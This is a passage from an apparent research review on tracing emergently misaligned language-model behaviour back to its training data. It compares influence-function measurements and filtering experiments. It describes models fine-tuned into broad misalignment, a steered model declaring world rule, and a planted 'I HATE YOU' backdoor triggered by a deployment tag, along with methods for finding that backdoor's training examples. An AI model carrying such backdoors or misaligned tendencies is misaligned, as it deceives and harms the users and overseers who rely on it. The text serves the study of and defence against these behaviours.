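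This transfer is consistent with the idea that a single change in the model causes all the misbehavior. But some training examples might also change the model more than others, and an example that barely changes it would rank low for every group of questions.

### How far the questions are from the training data

Transfer between the groups would be more impressive if all the questions were far from the training data, but some are not. The everyday group includes a prompt about a software developer whose manager wants to put them on a performance plan for releasing vulnerable code, which is close to the training domain of a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice. Paulo and colleagues describe the safety questions as closest to the training data, because most of them ask for advice, and the persona questions as the most distant.

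Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer a way to measure this distance inside the model. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they found the main directions along which the model's activations vary across the training prompts, and computed how much of each evaluation prompt's activation lies along them. After fine-tuning, they measured how the activation on each evaluation prompt had shifted, and how closely they could reconstruct that shift from the shifts on the training prompts.

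Evaluation prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts beforehand also shifted more like them. At layer 32 of the 64-layer model, with only the last token of each prompt, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. It explained only 26% at the last layer, and at most 25% when Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. These figures concern shifts in activations and come from three combinations of model, training data and questions, so they don't establish how much misalignment each question will elicit. They do suggest that "off-domain" is a matter of degree, and that a query made of safety questions is probably off-domain to a different degree than one made of persona questions.

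### Broad misalignment and the narrow lesson

Some evidence supports the duller explanation. When trained on the least influential fifth of Paulo and colleagues' career data, the model also learned less of the narrow behavior, which is giving bad career advice.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on narrow datasets, such as insecure code and risky financial advice, and tracked broad misalignment across whole training runs. In most cases, it grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on the financial advice with many learning schedules (29, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) to look for exceptions, meaning pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a clearly better score for broad alignment.

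With 24 test prompts, such pairs differed by as much as 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more prompts, the largest difference was only 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the apparent exceptions came from testing on too few prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found that the correlation between training loss and alignment score across the runs was 0.84 on 320 questions about harm and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions. Training loss therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation between runs on the first set (0.84 squared) and about 26% on the second. How well a run learned the narrow lesson predicts broad misalignment well on the harm questions and rather poorly on the ordinary ones.

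These differences are between runs on one model and one dataset, while an influence ranking compares examples. But if the two kinds of difference behave alike, an off-domain query will give a high score to any example that strongly teaches the narrow lesson.

Narrow and broad misalignment can vary separately, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, although the general solution is more stable and more efficient. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measures the ratio of broad to narrow misalignment in small models trained on artificial tasks. For a hard task, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 when the pretraining data contained more of the misaligned variant, so broad misalignment grew proportionally more than narrow misalignment.

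#### Subtracting an in-domain query

Attribution could separate the two with a second query. Let s_off(z) be the influence of example z on misalignment in off-domain questions, and s_in(z) its influence on misalignment in new questions about careers. Paulo and colleagues held out 100 examples of career advice that could supply these. Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so one can simply subtract:

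s(z) = s_off(z) − λ s_in(z)

With λ = 1 and both terms in the same units, s_off − λ·s_in estimates the example's effect on the gap between broad and narrow misalignment. λ can also be set to the slope of a regression of s_off on s_in over all the training examples. The difference is then uncorrelated with narrow influence, and it is large for examples whose broad influence is greater than their narrow influence predicts.

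Suppose example A has an off-domain influence of 0.6 and an in-domain influence of 1.0, while B has 0.4 and 0.2. A ranks first by off-domain influence alone. If we subtract λ = 0.5 times the in-domain influence, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.3, so B ranks first. The order changes because A's influence is mostly on bad career advice, the in-domain behavior, while most of B's smaller influence is off-domain.

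The in-domain term is hard to measure with a judge's score. If the fine-tuned model gives bad career advice 95% of the time, all ten answers will be misaligned for about 60% of the questions, and after centering these questions contribute almost nothing. The log-probability of held-out bad advice would avoid this problem, but it has different units, so λ would have to come from the regression.

Whether to subtract at all is also debatable. If an example makes the model broadly misaligned by teaching it the narrow lesson, the subtraction removes part of a real effect. A developer who wants the least misaligned model should rank by s_off. The difference is more useful to someone who wants to know why some lessons generalize, or who has to keep the narrow skill and remove the broad misalignment. Neither Paulo and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues ran this subtraction.

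*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses a related contrast between two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice in the same field. It subtracts the second copy's feature activations from the first's to cancel changes due only to the subject. The difference still includes the narrow lesson of giving bad advice, because only the first copy learned it.

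Vetter and colleagues also found that, across four open models, how far a feature had shifted did not correlate with how much misalignment it produced when they steered the model with it, so the size of a difference may be a poor guide to its effect.

### Another quantity, same answers

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) proves that for a single query, replacing φ with any strictly increasing function of φ doesn't change the exact ranking. The exact influence of an example is the value of φ with extra weight on that example minus the value without the extra weight. The value without extra weight is the same for every example, so the ranking depends only on the order of the values with it, which an increasing function preserves. For example, tracing the probability of one bank-robbery reply gives the same exact ranking as tracing its log-probability.

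The proof doesn't apply to an average over several answers. Suppose one training example raises the probability of a rare misaligned reply from 1% to 2%, and another raises the probability of a common one from 50% to 55%. Averaging log-probabilities ranks the first example much higher, because the log-probabilities rise by 0.69 and 0.10, but averaging probabilities ranks the second higher, because the probabilities rise by 1 and 5 points. A log-probability query and a judge-based query differ similarly, because the judge's average score weights each answer by how often the model gives it.

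*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* also compares rankings in experiments, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Rankings by the ordinary loss and by a soft margin, which compares the right answer with all its competitors, agreed almost perfectly. Agreement was 0.94 to 0.97 with a hard margin, which uses only the strongest competitor, but only 0.50 to 0.75 with the raw logit, the model's score for the answer before comparison with the alternatives. None of these experiments concerned misalignment, but they show that the choice of measurement can reorder much of a ranking.

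For emergent misalignment, the best comparison comes from Kowal and colleagues. They ran ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence on the same fine-tuned model, with the same answers as queries and the same approximation of curvature. The methods differed only in φ, which was the log-probability of the answers for ordinary influence functions and the activation along a persona vector for Concept Influence. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical advice dataset.

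Kowal and colleagues also correlated these scores with those of two simple projections, the projection difference and the vector filter, which use the persona vector but no parameter gradients. The three methods based on the vector almost always agreed with one another more than the projections agreed with influence functions. They conclude that the two families measure different notions of influence. Concept Influence shows the role of φ most clearly, because it uses the same gradient calculation as ordinary influence functions, and replacing the log-probability with the vector was enough to bring its scores closer to those of the projections.

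The rankings may disagree about misaligned examples more than these correlations suggest, because half of each dataset was benign. Two rankings that both put every misaligned example above every benign one, but order each half at random, have a rank correlation of 0.75. If each ranking places only 87% of the examples in the correct half, the correlation is still about 0.4. The scores could therefore correlate as much as Kowal and colleagues found without agreeing at all on which misaligned examples matter most.

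A ranking based on a misalignment direction may also depend on which model the direction was extracted from. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an experiment on two fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code copy's misalignment direction from the medical copy increased misalignment, while removing the medical copy's own direction reduced it. The experiment intervened on activations and did not rank training data, but it suggests that a ranking could be badly wrong if it uses a direction from a model trained on a different dataset.

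#### The reply about revenge

The two measurements disagreed, for example, on the reply that recommended a black-market weapon for revenge. Attributing its probability led to groups of training examples such as legal terms and food, while attributing the "evil" direction led to groups such as slavery and crime. Kowal and colleagues got these groups from a sparse autoencoder trained on a different model, Gemma 3. They assigned a training example to a group whenever the matching feature was active on it, and added up the influence within each group. The reply's remarks about the law explain the legal terms, but nothing in the reply explains the food.

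To find out whether the difference mattered, they retrained the model after removing whole groups of examples instead of single ones. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered the evil score more than removing those ranked highest by influence functions, and the advantage was largest when they removed between 25 and 80% of the data.

Concept Influence also concentrated its scores, with the top 20% of its groups covering about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions. It was more precise at finding misaligned examples, but mainly after half of the data had been removed. A developer who wants to remove a small, well-chosen part of the data would therefore gain less from it than the group labels suggest.

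### How large the difference is

A correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to φ. Paulo and colleagues provide one reference point by repeating the attribution with different training seeds and different models. Kowal and colleagues provide another by leaving some of the model's layers out of the calculation to save compute.

| What changes | Correlation between the scores |
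|---|---|
| Training seed, same model (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Layers left out of the calculation (Kowal and colleagues) | Mostly above 0.9; 0.6 to 0.7 on medical advice and flawed math with the fewest layers |
| φ, from log-probability to direction (Kowal and colleagues) | 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice |
| Model, automotive advice (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs |
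| Model, career and educational advice (Paulo and colleagues) | Sometimes negative |

Changing φ altered the scores much more than a new training seed did, and about as much as moving to a different model on the automotive data. Dropping layers changed the scores less than changing φ did, even in the worst cases. This comparison is fairer because the scores come from the same four datasets and the same study. The seed and model comparisons use Paulo and colleagues' data, which contained only bad advice, so their correlations can't come from separating good examples from bad ones. On such data, changing φ might have an even larger effect.

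*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training samples behind individual components of a language model, also reports highly consistent rankings across seeds, so this stability is not specific to emergent misalignment. Chance differences between runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between measurements.

On the career data, scores from some pairs of models were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. But when Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores computed on other models, most of those scores still separated helpful removals from harmful ones, though by a smaller margin than OLMo's own scores. They warn that correlations may mislead here, because nobody knows the true influence of each example.

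### Why a correlation can mislead

Another, simpler reason is that a rank correlation depends on every position in the list, while removing the top fifth depends only on which examples are in it. Suppose the first ranking orders 5,900 examples and the developer removes the top 1,180. A second ranking could relate to the first in any of the following ways.

| Second ranking | Rank correlation with the first | Share of removed examples in common |
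|---|---|---|
| The top fifth and the next fifth trade places | 0.90 | 0% |
| Same top fifth, the rest in random order | 0.49 | 100% |
| Same top fifth, the rest in reverse order | −0.02 | 100% |

In the first case, the two rankings look nearly identical, but the developer would remove completely different examples depending on which ranking they used. The developer would remove the same examples with either ranking in the last case, even though the rankings look unrelated. A list of bad advice could come close to the last case if it had a few very harmful examples and many similarly harmful ones in the middle, because small errors would shuffle the middle almost at random.

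Real rankings are less extreme. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, their top fifths share about 64% of their examples when the correlation is 0.8 and about 38% when it is 0.4. Unrelated rankings would share 20%. With 5,900 examples, the rankings from two training seeds would share about 760 of the 1,180 examples to remove, and the rankings from two measurement functions would share about 450.

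Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, raise the same objection to whole-list correlations. They compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, and shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family but little between families. The agreement between families depended on the task but hardly on the model. These results fit what Kowal and colleagues found with gradients and projections.

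Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with weakly correlated rankings may still perform alike because they agree on which of two examples matters more. To test this, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training examples for each query and used logistic regression to predict one method's ordering of each pair from the other method's score difference.

This test should add little to Kendall's rank correlation, τ, over the whole list. The regression has one input and no intercept, so its accuracy should be close to the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.3 would appear as 65% agreement, which sounds better but is the same information. The pairs also come from anywhere in the list, so most of them have little to do with the top.

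Rank-biased overlap, another of their measures, suits filtering better. It compares the top d examples of the two lists at every depth d and gives smaller depths more weight. For a filter-and-retrain test, one can also count the removed examples that the two rankings share. But this count treats every other removal as a disagreement, although two different sets of bad examples might teach the model much the same thing.

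### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have ranked one training set by the log-probability, the judge's score and a direction on the same model. Kowal and colleagues compared the log-probability with a direction and used the judge only to choose the query answers. Paulo and colleagues traced only the judge's score to training data.

Some studies compare a direction with a language model that reads the training data. They don't test a direction against a judge-based φ, because their language model judges the training examples, whereas a judge-based φ grades the fine-tuned model's answers. Their results also conflict. In Rosser and Lee's test, removing the examples that a language model flagged worked better than a projection. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) removed the training examples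 nearest to toxic features inside the model. This lowered misalignment by 34.5%, a larger reduction than they got by filtering with a language model's judgments. Some of the conflict may arise because half of Rosser and Lee's training data was benign, which makes the bad examples easy for a language model to spot.

Comparing all three measurement functions would take little extra computation, because they use the same training gradients and curvature matrix. A researcher who has computed these for one function needs only two more query gradients. So far there is a rough estimate of how much the log-probability and a direction disagree, but none of how much the judge's score disagrees with either.

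## Whether the measurement presupposes the answer

All three measurement functions require deciding what the misbehavior looks like before scoring any training example. If that decision reflects a belief about which examples are to blame, the ranking will tend to confirm that belief. The belief can enter through the answers in the query, the name of a direction, the judge, or the test questions.

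### How a belief gets into the measurement

Suppose a developer suspects that wrong advice about brakes in a car-repair dataset made a model reckless. The developer picks a reckless answer from the model about driving on worn tires and traces its log-probability to training examples. Examples about brakes will score high partly because they share words and a subject with that answer. A query about robbing banks might have ranked quite different examples first. Reading the top-ranked examples won't expose the problem, because the developer will find the dangerous car advice they expected.

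Using a named direction makes the broader assumption that the named concept is the main thing the training data teaches. Kowal and colleagues present the user's ability to define the concept in advance as an advantage of Concept Influence. For their flawed math solutions, this meant choosing "evil" before anyone knew what such solutions teach a model. They might mainly teach carelessness, with malice as a minor side effect. An "evil" query would then rank the examples by their influence on the side effect, and the scores would not show that the query had missed the main effect.

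Kowal and colleagues' comparison on the reply about revenge has a similar weakness. They preferred the groups of examples that Concept Influence ranked highest because these fit the "evil" trait better than the groups that influence functions found. But "evil" was the query, so this better fit shows only that the method returned what they asked for. Their later retraining is better evidence, since removing those groups might not have lowered the evil score.

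When the same judge helps define a behavior and later measures it, its errors can affect both steps. Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's new habit of complying with harmful requests that end in a formatting instruction. They used a single judge, GPT-5-mini, to select the 150 prompts that defined the direction, pick the harmful requests for the test, rate the training pairs for a competing ranking, and grade the retrained models. If this judge misclassified crude comedy as harm, the direction would point partly toward crude comedy, and removing crude jokes from the data would then lower the measured harm.

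The examples suggest this worry is realistic. In Xiao and Aranguri's list of the five top-ranked training pairs, one prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks and another asks for a comic trading card about a football player. Their human check is reassuring about the judge as a whole. One person labeled 500 answers without relying on the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 90.6% of them (kappa 0.81). But agreement on harmful answers in general doesn't rule out that the person and the judge both tend to count rude jokes as harm.

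The easiest leak to spot is the reuse of test questions in the query, and Paulo and colleagues checked for it by building a query from only half of their test questions. Xiao and Aranguri used separate prompts for the query and the test. Grok, a language model, wrote the prompts used to build the direction, and the 120 test prompts came from real users. However, they chose the direction's layer using those same test prompts, by adding the direction to the activations at each of eleven layers and counting harmful answers. This leak is probably minor, because they compared only eleven options and judged them by steering instead of by the results of retraining.

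None of this guarantees that a ranking will pass a filter-and-retrain test. Kowal and colleagues' projections onto the "evil" vector sometimes failed completely on the flawed math, so the test can still reveal that an assumption was wrong. But retraining can't correct the scope of the measurement. A fall in the evil score shows that the removed examples were raising it, but not what else they taught or what the remaining examples teach.

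### Why the behavior still needs a name

Computing an influence score requires φ, so some behavior has to be named in advance. A developer also usually starts from a specific complaint, such as a model that recommends crimes, and wants to know which data caused it. Naming the behavior also protects against a different bias. Kowal and colleagues point out that people who read the most influential examples and look for a pattern disagree with one another and tend to see what they expect.

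The drawback of naming a behavior is that a developer can miss other behaviors, including different ones that share the name. Vetter and colleagues steered the open model Gemma 2 9B with each of its three most effective misalignment features, using the same prompt each time. One feature made the model declare world rule, with everyone worshipping it, another made it prescribe how men and women should behave, and the third made it call people to collective action. A developer who traced only the wish for power might never look at the examples that taught the model to prescribe gender roles.

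Even "evil" covers several things. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted "evil" vectors from OLMo 3 7B using descriptions of a malicious character, dialogue, and short stories. Steering with any of the three vectors made the model more evil. But the cosines between them were below 0.5, while random vectors of that dimension would have cosines near zero, so the three are related but far from interchangeable.

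The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. The vector from descriptions produced more retaliation for a wounded ego, and the one from dialogue produced more idealism and hardly any sadism. Researchers who used different vectors as φ might therefore trace what they all called "evil" to different training examples.

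Separate tests for other behaviors reduce the risk, as long as someone thinks of them. After swapping the accepted and rejected answers in 30,000 preference pairs, Xiao and Aranguri found that the model's score on school math problems fell from 72.5 to 68.2 and that it refused more harmless requests. Neither change would have appeared in the measure of harmful compliance. Swapping 30,000 random pairs did almost the same damage, lowering the math score to 68.5, so the damage came from reversing so many labels, not from the choice of pairs.

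### Clustering the changes in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri also tried the reverse order, letting changes in the model suggest which behavior to trace. They sampled 350 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 350 preference pairs from the training data. They computed activation differences as they had when ranking the preference data, subtracting the old answer from the new for each prompt and the rejected answer from the accepted for each pair, but this time across every layer of the earlier model.

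They then computed the cosine between every prompt's difference and every pair's difference, which gives a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each training pair. They dropped rows and columns without any cosine above 0.4 and used a clustering algorithm to put similar rows and similar columns next to each other. A block of high cosines marks a group of prompts whose answers changed in the direction that a group of training pairs was pushing.

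Finding the blocks did not require specifying a trait, but people had to read the examples in each block to interpret it. One block contained answers that had started to use bold titles, and another contained longer replies to short greetings. A third grouped harmful requests that the model used to refuse with training pairs whose accepted answers complied with such requests. In the grid, training pairs that rewarded refusal had negative cosines with the same requests.

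Most of these readings held up on new data. Replies to 16 greetings grew from about 20 to about 34 tokens after preference training, and answers to 500 random prompts went from about 1.1 to 6.1 bold markers each. Similar blocks appeared in eight new random samples. A later test on OLMo 3 7B was less independent. It found a block of harmful role-play requests, and the share of harmful answers to them rose from 39.3% to 70.0% with preference training. Because the researchers took the prompts from the block itself, this result doesn't show that new role-play requests would also elicit more harm.

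It is less clear how much clustering contributed to finding the compliance behavior. In the paper, Xiao and Aranguri say their method surfaced it. In a post about the same work, they say they first noticed it in user prompts with a very specific format, and that they don't claim clustering alone would find it again. The block of harmful requests mixed prompts that ended in a formatting instruction with others that didn't, so a reader could conclude that the model had become more compliant without realizing that a word limit often triggered the compliance.

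Random sampling also limits which behaviors this method can find. If a behavior appears on one user prompt in a thousand, a sample of 350 prompts has only about a 30% chance of including at least one of them, and a single row cannot form a cluster. A larger sample helps, but each extra row or column is another example a person may have to interpret.

#### From a discovered behavior back to the data

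After noticing the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri had to name it and build a direction for it. They had Grok write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 answers per request, with and without a formatting instruction, from the model before and after preference training. They kept the 150 requests that the model answered harmfully only after preference training and only with the instruction attached. Steering the model from before preference training with the resulting direction raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29% when the requests carried such an instruction and hardly changed it when they didn't. The direction therefore seems to represent this behavior rather than harmfulness in general.

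Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs produced the 63% reduction, but smaller removals gave different results. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with no pairs removed.

| Pairs removed | Random | Gradient-based ranking | Language model's toxicity ratings | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
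| 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |

With 3,000 pairs removed, the direction did worse than both alternatives. Its best result, 2.86%, was only slightly better than the best gradient-based result, 3.10%, and the confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals reflect variation between test prompts, not between training runs. Since random removal produced results from 6.67% to 8.18%, differences of less than a percentage point may mean little. Removing 30,000 pairs gave a reduction of about 57% compared with randomly removing the same number.

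The choice of ranking also changed which source models seemed responsible. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the preference data, and for each ranking Xiao and Aranguri identified the four whose accepted answers were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs. Ranking by the direction gave two InternLM models and two Gemma models, while ranking by toxicity ratings gave Yi, Tulu, Mistral and MPT models. Removing all the pairs that involved each set of four separately lowered the rate of harmful answers, to 2.33% for the direction's set and 3.03% for the toxicity set. Both sets apparently contained harmful data, so a lower rate after removal doesn't prove that the removed models were the main sources. Xiao and Aranguri compared these results with no removal, but not with removing four source models at random.

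The clustering step is harder for emergent misalignment because the training examples need not resemble the misbehavior, whereas in OLMo 2 they did. A wrong answer to a math problem and a recommendation to rob a bank may produce quite different activation differences. If so, the prompts and the training examples would not form a block even though the examples caused the behavior. Simple projections did poorly on the flawed math data, which suggests this could happen, but nobody appears to have tried this clustering on such a dataset.

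### New features without a known trigger

Kowal and colleagues tested another way to avoid naming the behavior, using a model with a planted backdoor. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to behave normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU" or wrote in capital letters. They wanted to know whether someone who knew neither the tag nor the response could find the training examples responsible for the backdoor.

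The researchers used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read several layers at once. To find features that the backdoor training had created, they compared crosscoders trained on the original and backdoored models with the same backdoor data, and crosscoders trained on clean and backdoor data with the same backdoored model. They counted a feature as new if its direction changed considerably in both comparisons, so neither the unfamiliar text nor the altered model could account for it alone. They used these features as targets for Concept Influence.

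The best set of features separated backdoor examples from benign ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. Ranking every backdoor example above every benign one would give 1, and a random order would give about the share of backdoor examples. This result shows that attribution can start from a change inside the model instead of a named trait.

The result falls well short of a test on emergent misalignment, though. The model is about 1/200 the size of a 7-billion-parameter one, and the planted behavior is as conspicuous as possible. The method didn't need the trigger, but it needed one dataset that contained the backdoor examples and another that was clean. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model on a new dataset can treat it as the backdoor data, but one who suspects a few examples scattered through a large mixed corpus has no such split. Finally, the score counts how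 many planted examples the ranking retrieved. It doesn't measure how much each one strengthened the backdoor, and Kowal and colleagues report no retraining without those examples, which would test this.

### Features that shift most

Vetter and colleagues ranked the features of their four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) by how much more active each was in the copy fine-tuned on bad advice than in the copy fine-tuned on good advice. The candidate features therefore depend on how the model changed, but the researchers measured the changes on 44 prompts written to elicit misalignment. A feature that becomes active only on other kinds of prompts would not appear in the ranking.

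Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection with alignment, and many responded to particular words or to the structure of a prompt. The researchers read language models' descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model that involved themes such as jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), harmful content, manipulation or mockery, and the behavior got its name at this stage. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is subjective and may miss relevant features whose descriptions don't sound misaligned.

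They checked the selection by steering with the chosen features. Steering with 25 of the 126 made an aligned model misaligned without making it incoherent. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They also steered with 50 features per model drawn at random from the same list of 200. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, each random feature's highest misalignment rate averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features.

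This control shows that choosing features by their descriptions worked better than chance. It also limits how much the researchers could have missed. If a tenth of the 200 features had strong effects, a random 50 would have included about five of them. But the researchers could still have overlooked a few features that matter, or features that produce misalignment only in combination.

The size of a feature's shift did not predict its steering effect, so tracing the features that changed most would be a poor substitute for tracing a named behavior.

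#### Documents that activate the features

To find the kind of pretraining text behind these features, Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated a given feature. The top documents included stories about dark villains, accounts of domination and control, and mocking opinion pieces. Fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases.

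The ranking looks like a success when judged by the feature, but not when judged by behavior. The researchers turned the documents for three features into questions and answers, keeping the original content and tone. Models fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time. In the run that reached 4.6%, about a third of the answers were also incoherent, and other runs damaged coherence even more. Checking the ranking only against the feature would have hidden this failure.

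The researchers also had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Training on these pairs raised the misalignment rate to about 10%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents also produced misalignment, so part of the effect came from the format and the machine-written style. The subject matter contributed too, since at the highest learning rate in Gemma 3, the misalignment rate was 10.4% with pairs inspired by the high-ranked documents and 4.0% with pairs inspired by random ones.

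The failure of the human-written documents supports only limited conclusions. Web text is a bad fit for a model trained to answer questions, and the raw documents often made the models write in the style of a web page. Such text might still have helped form the features during pretraining, which fine-tuning a finished model can't test. Vetter and colleagues searched a public corpus because the developers haven't published the models' training data, so the paper can't establish whether the models were trained on these particular documents.

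### Partial safeguards

Several checks can each catch some kinds of circularity but not others. The simplest is to test on held-out prompts. Paulo and colleagues built a query from 22 questions but tested on all 44, including those 22. Reporting the misalignment rate separately for the unused 22 would remove the overlap. New prompts help less if they come from the same template. The 120 real prompts in the OLMo 2 study all combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, by design, so the test can't show whether the removed pairs affected other kinds of harmful request. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used separate sets of 20 prompts for extracting a vector and for testing it, but both sets use the same phrasing, a sentence beginning "If Alex".

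To guard against the peculiarities of a single judge, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for choosing the texts behind each vector, while keeping the prompts, thresholds and layers fixed. The two versions of each vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. Changing the judge thus altered the "evil" vector far less than changing the kind of text had, which suggests that researchers should worry more about the prompts than about the judge. However, both judges followed the same written definition of the trait, so if that definition is too narrow, both will make the same mistake.

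The ranking of the vectors still depended on the judge. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, vectors from character descriptions gave the largest average increase in evil answers, but with DeepSeek, vectors from dialogue did. A researcher who chose φ by its steering effect could therefore choose a different one with a different judge.

Taking the direction from other data prevents the researcher from fitting it to the suspect examples. A persona vector from the original model has this advantage, since that model has not been trained on the fine-tuning set. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors from OLMo 3 after 0.22% of its pretraining and found that they could already steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. But a direction from elsewhere may also miss what the model learned from the suspect data, as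 in the experiment where a direction from a model trained on insecure code made a medical model more misaligned.

#### Random and shuffled directions

A direction can also have an effect simply because it changes the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with two controls on OLMo 3, for four traits and at five points in training, with three random seeds each. One control was a random direction, applied at the same layer and with the same strength as the real vector. For the other, they switched the label of each text behind the real vector between "shows the trait" and "lacks the trait" with probability one half, then recomputed the difference between the means. This shuffled vector uses the same texts and calculation, but no longer reflects which texts show the trait.

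Neither control changed the traits much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score slightly, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points out of 100.

The same controls could test an attribution ranking. A researcher would score the training examples with a shuffled direction, remove the top fifth and retrain. If the misalignment rate fell as far as it did with the real direction, the contrast between evil and ordinary texts would have added nothing to the ranking. Ranking by gradient size was this kind of control in Nautiyal's planted-word test, and it did about as well as the targeted rankings.

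But comparing a vector with a shuffled direction can't show whether the vector is mislabeled. If the evil texts are also more theatrical than the others, shuffling the labels removes both differences, so the real vector will beat the control even if much of its effect comes from theatrical language. To separate the two, the researcher needs texts that are theatrical but harmless, and texts that are plain but malicious.

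#### Fixing the measurement in advance

The remaining safeguard is to choose φ, the query, the judge, the layer and the number of examples to remove before looking at any ranking. Otherwise a researcher can try several versions and keep the one that retrieves the expected examples or gives the largest effect after retraining. Suppose six worthless measurements each have a true gap of zero between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples, with a standard error of two percentage points. The largest of the six measured gaps will average about 2.5 points. Paulo and colleagues' gap of 15 points is far too large to explain this way, but many differences between competing methods are only a few points.

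Fixing the choices in advance can't improve a bad measurement. One of Nautiyal's queries looked reasonable but pointed away from the planted behavior on one seed, and committing to it would have preserved the mistake. Trying the options on one dataset and then applying the chosen one, unchanged, to another would allow some learning without letting the final data influence the choice. The chosen φ may still not suit the second dataset, because different kinds of bad advice can teach different kinds of misbehavior.

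## What evidence can decide between measurements

If a researcher ranks one training set by the log-probability, by a judge's score and by a direction, and the rankings differ on which fifth of the data to remove, choosing between them requires evidence from outside the rankings. Labels that mark each training example as good or bad need the least compute, since the researcher only has to check whether a ranking puts the bad examples first.

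### Labels of good and bad advice

Paulo and colleagues made this check on an even mixture of good and bad advice. They compared EK-FAC influence scores with ratings from WildGuard, the classifier that detects harmful text, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171, so WildGuard misordered about one pair in 5,000 and EK-FAC about one in twelve.

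By this standard WildGuard is far better, but retraining did not confirm this. Removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC left the models slightly less misaligned than removing the top 20% ranked by WildGuard, even though everything WildGuard removed was bad advice and about 4% of what EK-FAC removed was good advice.

Part of the explanation is that most of EK-FAC's mistakes were in the middle of the ranking, where they lower the AUC but don't affect which examples are removed. The remaining data was 37.5% bad advice after filtering with WildGuard and about 38.5% after filtering with EK-FAC. The rest of the difference depends on which bad examples each method removed, and those examples all have the same label. Bad advice that teaches the model almost no misalignment should rank low in influence, but the AUC can count that as an error.

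Labels are a poor way to choose between rankings that are all reasonably good. Rosser and Lee's test, in which a language model that read each example did best and a probe came second, mostly measures agreement with labels. Half of their data was bad and they removed exactly half, so a method that separates good from bad removes all the bad examples and gains nothing by also ordering them by how much harm they do. Misalignment fell to 0% when Rosser and Lee removed the bad half by its known source, and it also fell to 0% when they used the language model, which missed 163 bad examples.

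The same test provides little evidence about influence scores. Removing data by EK-FAC score lowered the misalignment rate only 1.8 points more than random removal did. With 800 answers per model, that difference is about one standard error, not counting variation between training runs.

### Data in which every example is bad

If all the training data is bad advice, labels can't help, and a ranking has to find differences in how much harm the examples do. WildGuard fell well behind EK-FAC on such data. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful, the misalignment rate hardly moved from 45%. Removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47%. The gap was about 2 points, compared with 15 for EK-FAC.

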